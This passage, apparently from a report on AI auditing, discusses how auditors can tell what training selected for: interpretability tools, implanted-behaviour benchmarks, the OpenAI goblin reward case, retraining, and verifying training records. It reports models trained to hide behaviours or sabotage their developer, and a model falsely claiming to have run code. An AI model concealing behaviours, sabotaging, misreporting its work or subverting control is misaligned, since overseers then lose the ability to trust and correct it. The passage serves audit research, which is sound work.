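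Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tools produced false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. An auditor can check these claims against the text, but cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

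A tool's claims about a model also depend on how the tool itself was trained, including the examples it first learned from. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who changed only the sample descriptions used at the start of a tool's training. Once the tool was fully trained, a language model rated 0.7 per cent of the tool's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the original version.

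In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had more success reducing errors. They made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In a separate test, they looked for signs that a model knew it was inventing information, and falsely detected such signs in only about 1 per cent of honest transcripts.

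Their tools did not improve at judging whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. This task is especially relevant to objectives because it requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several tools that read internal activity, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would do if the prompt were different. A claim that a model pursues a goal is partly a claim about what it would do in other circumstances, so its activity in one situation may not be enough to support the claim.

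### Implanted behaviours and natural ones

All the models in AuditBench learned their behaviours from data written for the purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training, since narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. Training the models not to admit their behaviours may have made them harder to find. Researchers usually defend implanting behaviours on the grounds that nobody can score an audit without knowing the right answer, and implanting a behaviour is the simplest way to know it.

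There is good reason to use implanted behaviours, but the success rates don't necessarily apply to other models. The best tool lost most of its advantage when only the training method changed, so there is little reason to expect the tools to rank the same way on behaviours that nobody implanted. AuditBench is more useful for learning how tools fail than for estimating the chance that an audit of a released model would succeed.

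It also contains no harmless models, so it can't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither, and identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. But with only two harmless models, an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all such models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

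Another option is to use behaviours that arose naturally and have already been confirmed by other means. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on two such behaviours. The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

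An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model to show each behaviour while letting only 5 per cent of the trainable weights change. It reached 64 per cent of the score that full training gave for false claims about code, and zero for the other two behaviours. Those two might simply be harder to teach, but comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express apparent distress in long conversations, learned to do so about as fully with 15 to 25 per cent of the weights as with all of them, while two models without that tendency did not. An auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to use this method, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

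Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that arose naturally, in which the auditors did not know what to suspect. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the message contained any plausible cue. These descriptions led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. To confirm this, they had to search the training data, where they found such examples.

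## Evidence from outside the weights: records, retraining and access to developers

Researchers had to check the training data to confirm their guess about why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian. An auditor who wants to establish a selection criterion usually needs such records too. Useful records include the reward code, the training data, logs, checkpoints, the models rejected in favor of the released one, and anything the developers wrote about their aims, though any of these can be misleading.

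### Rewards, data and logs

An auditor can settle some questions by reading the code that computed the reward, such as whether CoinRun's engineers rewarded reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand wall. But part of a language model's reward often comes from another network, and the surrounding code doesn't show which outputs that network scores highly, so the auditor has to query it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that needed several kinds of record. The company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew with later models. Conversations with users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times as high as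 in other conversations.

These figures could not show that a reward was responsible, because the instructions for the personality also asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, developers had reused model outputs as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

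GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. Someone who read only its weights might have found a tendency to mention creatures, but would have had little reason to connect it with a reward for a personality the model didn't offer. Asking the developers what they had wanted would not have helped either, because they didn't know they were rewarding mentions of creatures.

The comparison of outputs doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves. Responses that mentioned goblins may also have been livelier, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. In that case, goblins were selected only because they appeared in livelier responses. An auditor with access to the reward model could easily test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical responses and scoring both versions.

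Logs help show when a trait appeared, but developers often change several things between training stages, so the timing seldom identifies a single cause. Logs also contain only what someone thought to measure. Checkpoints are more useful here because an auditor can test them years later for a trait that nobody noticed at the time.

### The models that lost

Complete records of a single run would not reveal a choice among runs. For the firm with 32 shopping assistants, the auditor needs the selection rule and the other 31 models, or at least their test results.

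If all the candidates are available, the auditor can test what caused the choice without training anything. Suppose the firm scored each assistant on accuracy plus a bonus for recommending the firm's own products, and kept seed 17 because it scored highest. The auditor can rescore the candidates without the bonus. If another model now scores highest, the bonus caused the firm to keep seed 17. If seed 17 still scores highest, the bonus made no difference to the choice, even if the firm meant it to.

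But the firm might have made up its rule afterwards. If it ran 40 unrelated tests on 32 equally good models, any given model would have a 72 per cent chance of coming first on at least one of them. The firm could then cite that test as its reason. A rule is much better evidence if the firm can prove it wrote the rule before seeing the results. Records may also omit deleted runs, or an informal impression that decided the choice.

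### Documents, testimony and proof of purpose

Design documents, messages and interviews are the most direct evidence of developer intent. For example, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. But people in one company can have different aims, and anyone questioned after an incident has a reason to remember their own aims favourably.

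American courts have long had to decide whether a rule that looks neutral had a discriminatory purpose. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed evidence that can help to establish such a purpose, including the rule's effects, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure, and what the decision-makers said or wrote at the time. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that decision-makers have such a purpose only if they acted at least partly because of a harmful effect, rather than merely knowing about it and acting in spite of it. This test is close to Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of.

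A plaintiff suing the firm with 32 assistants would learn little from the training script, because the firm used the same one for all of them. An email asking for the most partial model would be much better evidence, as would proof that the firm normally released its most accurate model but once made an exception.

Purpose can be hard to prove even when the effects are serious. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claims about discriminatory effects to proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

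### Training the model again

Retraining is the most direct way to test whether part of the objective caused a trait. Developers change that part, keep everything else the same, and train several models on each version of the objective, using different random seeds. They then compare how many models have the trait under each version.

Several seeds are necessary because a trait can appear in some runs and not others by chance, as emergent misalignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Suppose a trait appears in all five runs with a certain reward and in none of the five without it. If the reward made no difference, the chance that the five runs with the trait would all be the ones with the reward is 1 in 252. With two runs in each group, the chance of the same split is 1 in 6.

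OpenAI's fix for the goblins would be hard to use as an experiment. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model does not mention goblins, either change could be the reason. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Mentions by GPT-5.4 fell in March 2026 because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which did not require changing the weights.

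A clean experiment would need four training runs, with the reward kept or removed and the creature words kept or filtered. Removing only the reward might leave the goblins in place even if the reward introduced them, because by then the fine-tuning examples contained them too. So a trait that survives retraining without the suspected cause may still have come from it.

In a small retraining experiment in 2025, Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about false facts, and the readable traces of fine-tuning faded. This supports their view that the narrow data caused the traces, but the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, which may explain part of the fading. A stricter comparison would have trained all the models until they had learned the facts equally well.

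Such experiments are cheap only for small models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. On chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour each to rent, one run would cost about $8 million, and ten runs over $80 million. Developers can save most of this by restarting from a checkpoint saved just before they introduced the suspected reward, although the result would then apply only to that pretrained model. They could also experiment on a smaller model, but it might respond differently to the same reward.

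A claim about selection concerns what would have happened if training had gone differently. Retraining can support such a claim, but inspecting the finished network can't, since even ablation reveals only what a part of the network does now. Retraining can't identify the original reward by itself, though. In CoinRun, rewarding the coin and rewarding the right-hand wall would both produce an agent that runs to the right, so the auditor still needs the records to find out which reward the engineers used.

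### Checking a claimed history

An auditor gets most of these records from the developers, who could falsify them. As a precaution, developers can sign a description of the training and tie it to a digital fingerprint of the finished model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a description could cover, including the data, training scripts, settings, random seeds and a checksum of the logs. A signature prevents anyone from quietly changing the description later, but a developer could still sign a false one.

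A verifier has to repeat at least part of the computation to check whether the description is true. Repeating all of it would take a lot of compute, and the final weights wouldn't match exactly because runs on real hardware differ slightly. In *proof-of-learning*, a method from 2021, developers save checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier then reruns a few segments and checks whether each one ends close to the next checkpoint.

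Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address developers who lie about their data. A dishonest developer could present the finished weights as the random starting weights, or join the beginning of one run to the end of another. To prevent the former, they calculate the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a function that turns any input into an unpredictable string, dᵢ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example would change both completely, so a developer can't choose convenient starting weights and then find a dataset that produces them.

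Choi and colleagues detect joined runs by relying on a language model's tendency to do unusually well on text it has just seen. They measure this effect by subtracting the loss on a given training example from the average loss on held-out text. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that example, then slowly declines. A checkpoint from elsewhere lacks this pattern, and testing 1 per cent of the examples was enough to reveal its absence.

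The memory test can't detect undisclosed data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub, amounting to 5 per cent, to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 training run. The memory test did not detect this, but the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. Modest additions to only a few segments could still go undetected.

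*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that creates the evidence during training. It stores a compact fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimizer's state at every update, and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. If a developer inserted 500 false updates, the chance of replaying at least one would be over 99 per cent. A verifier can also check whether a particular text was in the training data. In practice, the guarantee depends on the developer being unable to forge or alter an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines.

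Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried to avoid some of the recomputation by comparing gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own run. This exposed strong tampering with the gradients, but it could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics. Only rerunning segments caught those. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier reruns *k* segments, the probability of catching at least one fabricated segment is no less than 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When 10 per cent of the segments are fabricated and the verifier reruns 20, this lower bound is about 88 per cent.

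| Method | Size of the models tested | Cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | 70 million to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any segments rerun | Small additions of data, reinforcement learning, runs with other seeds |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time | Everything outside the training process |
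| Nguyen and colleagues | 100,000 to 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full training run | How the developer arrived at the setup |

All three methods leave out discarded runs. Choi and colleagues included the number r so that developers could run several experiments on the same data. The firm with 32 assistants could therefore provide a flawless history for seed 17 and never mention the rest. Nguyen and colleagues keep a permanent ledger of every run that a scientist submits, including rejected ones, but the scientist doesn't have to record any exploration done before submitting.

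A verified history may not settle the CoinRun question either. The two rewards were equal throughout training, so a record of the data and updates would be the same whichever one was used. The auditor would also need a signed copy of the code that calculated the reward, and proof that the engineers ran that code.

Developers could make discarded runs visible by registering every run before it starts. Without a register, an auditor could compare the computing time a firm declares with the time its machines were busy. This check would work better for pretraining than for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning one assistant took a thousandth of the computation needed for pretraining, 31 hidden runs would add only about 3 per cent to the total, which a firm could pass off as routine testing.

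### What outside assessors can see

Companies publish few of the records that these checks require. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. Outside assessors have also had little access to earlier stages of development. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Two companies changed their arrangements in the autumn of 2026.

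Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company says it is giving evaluators deep access to its information instead of publishing what it considers too sensitive, including training information. An article in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto the team's publications but can require redactions in certain categories, including details of model architectures.

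Access of this kind should extend to training records, and to rejected models if Anthropic has kept them. The public may still see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up research at the company, which doesn't require finding out why Anthropic kept one model over another.

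OpenAI divides its arrangement into narrower projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and includes protocols for on-site work and discussions with employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

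Two of the projects come close to studying what selects a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. To answer this, they will almost certainly need to examine rewards and training records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations after post-training. If OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide which models to keep, Transluce will be examining part of the selection criterion. To check an actual choice, it would also need the rejected models' results and the rule OpenAI used to decide.
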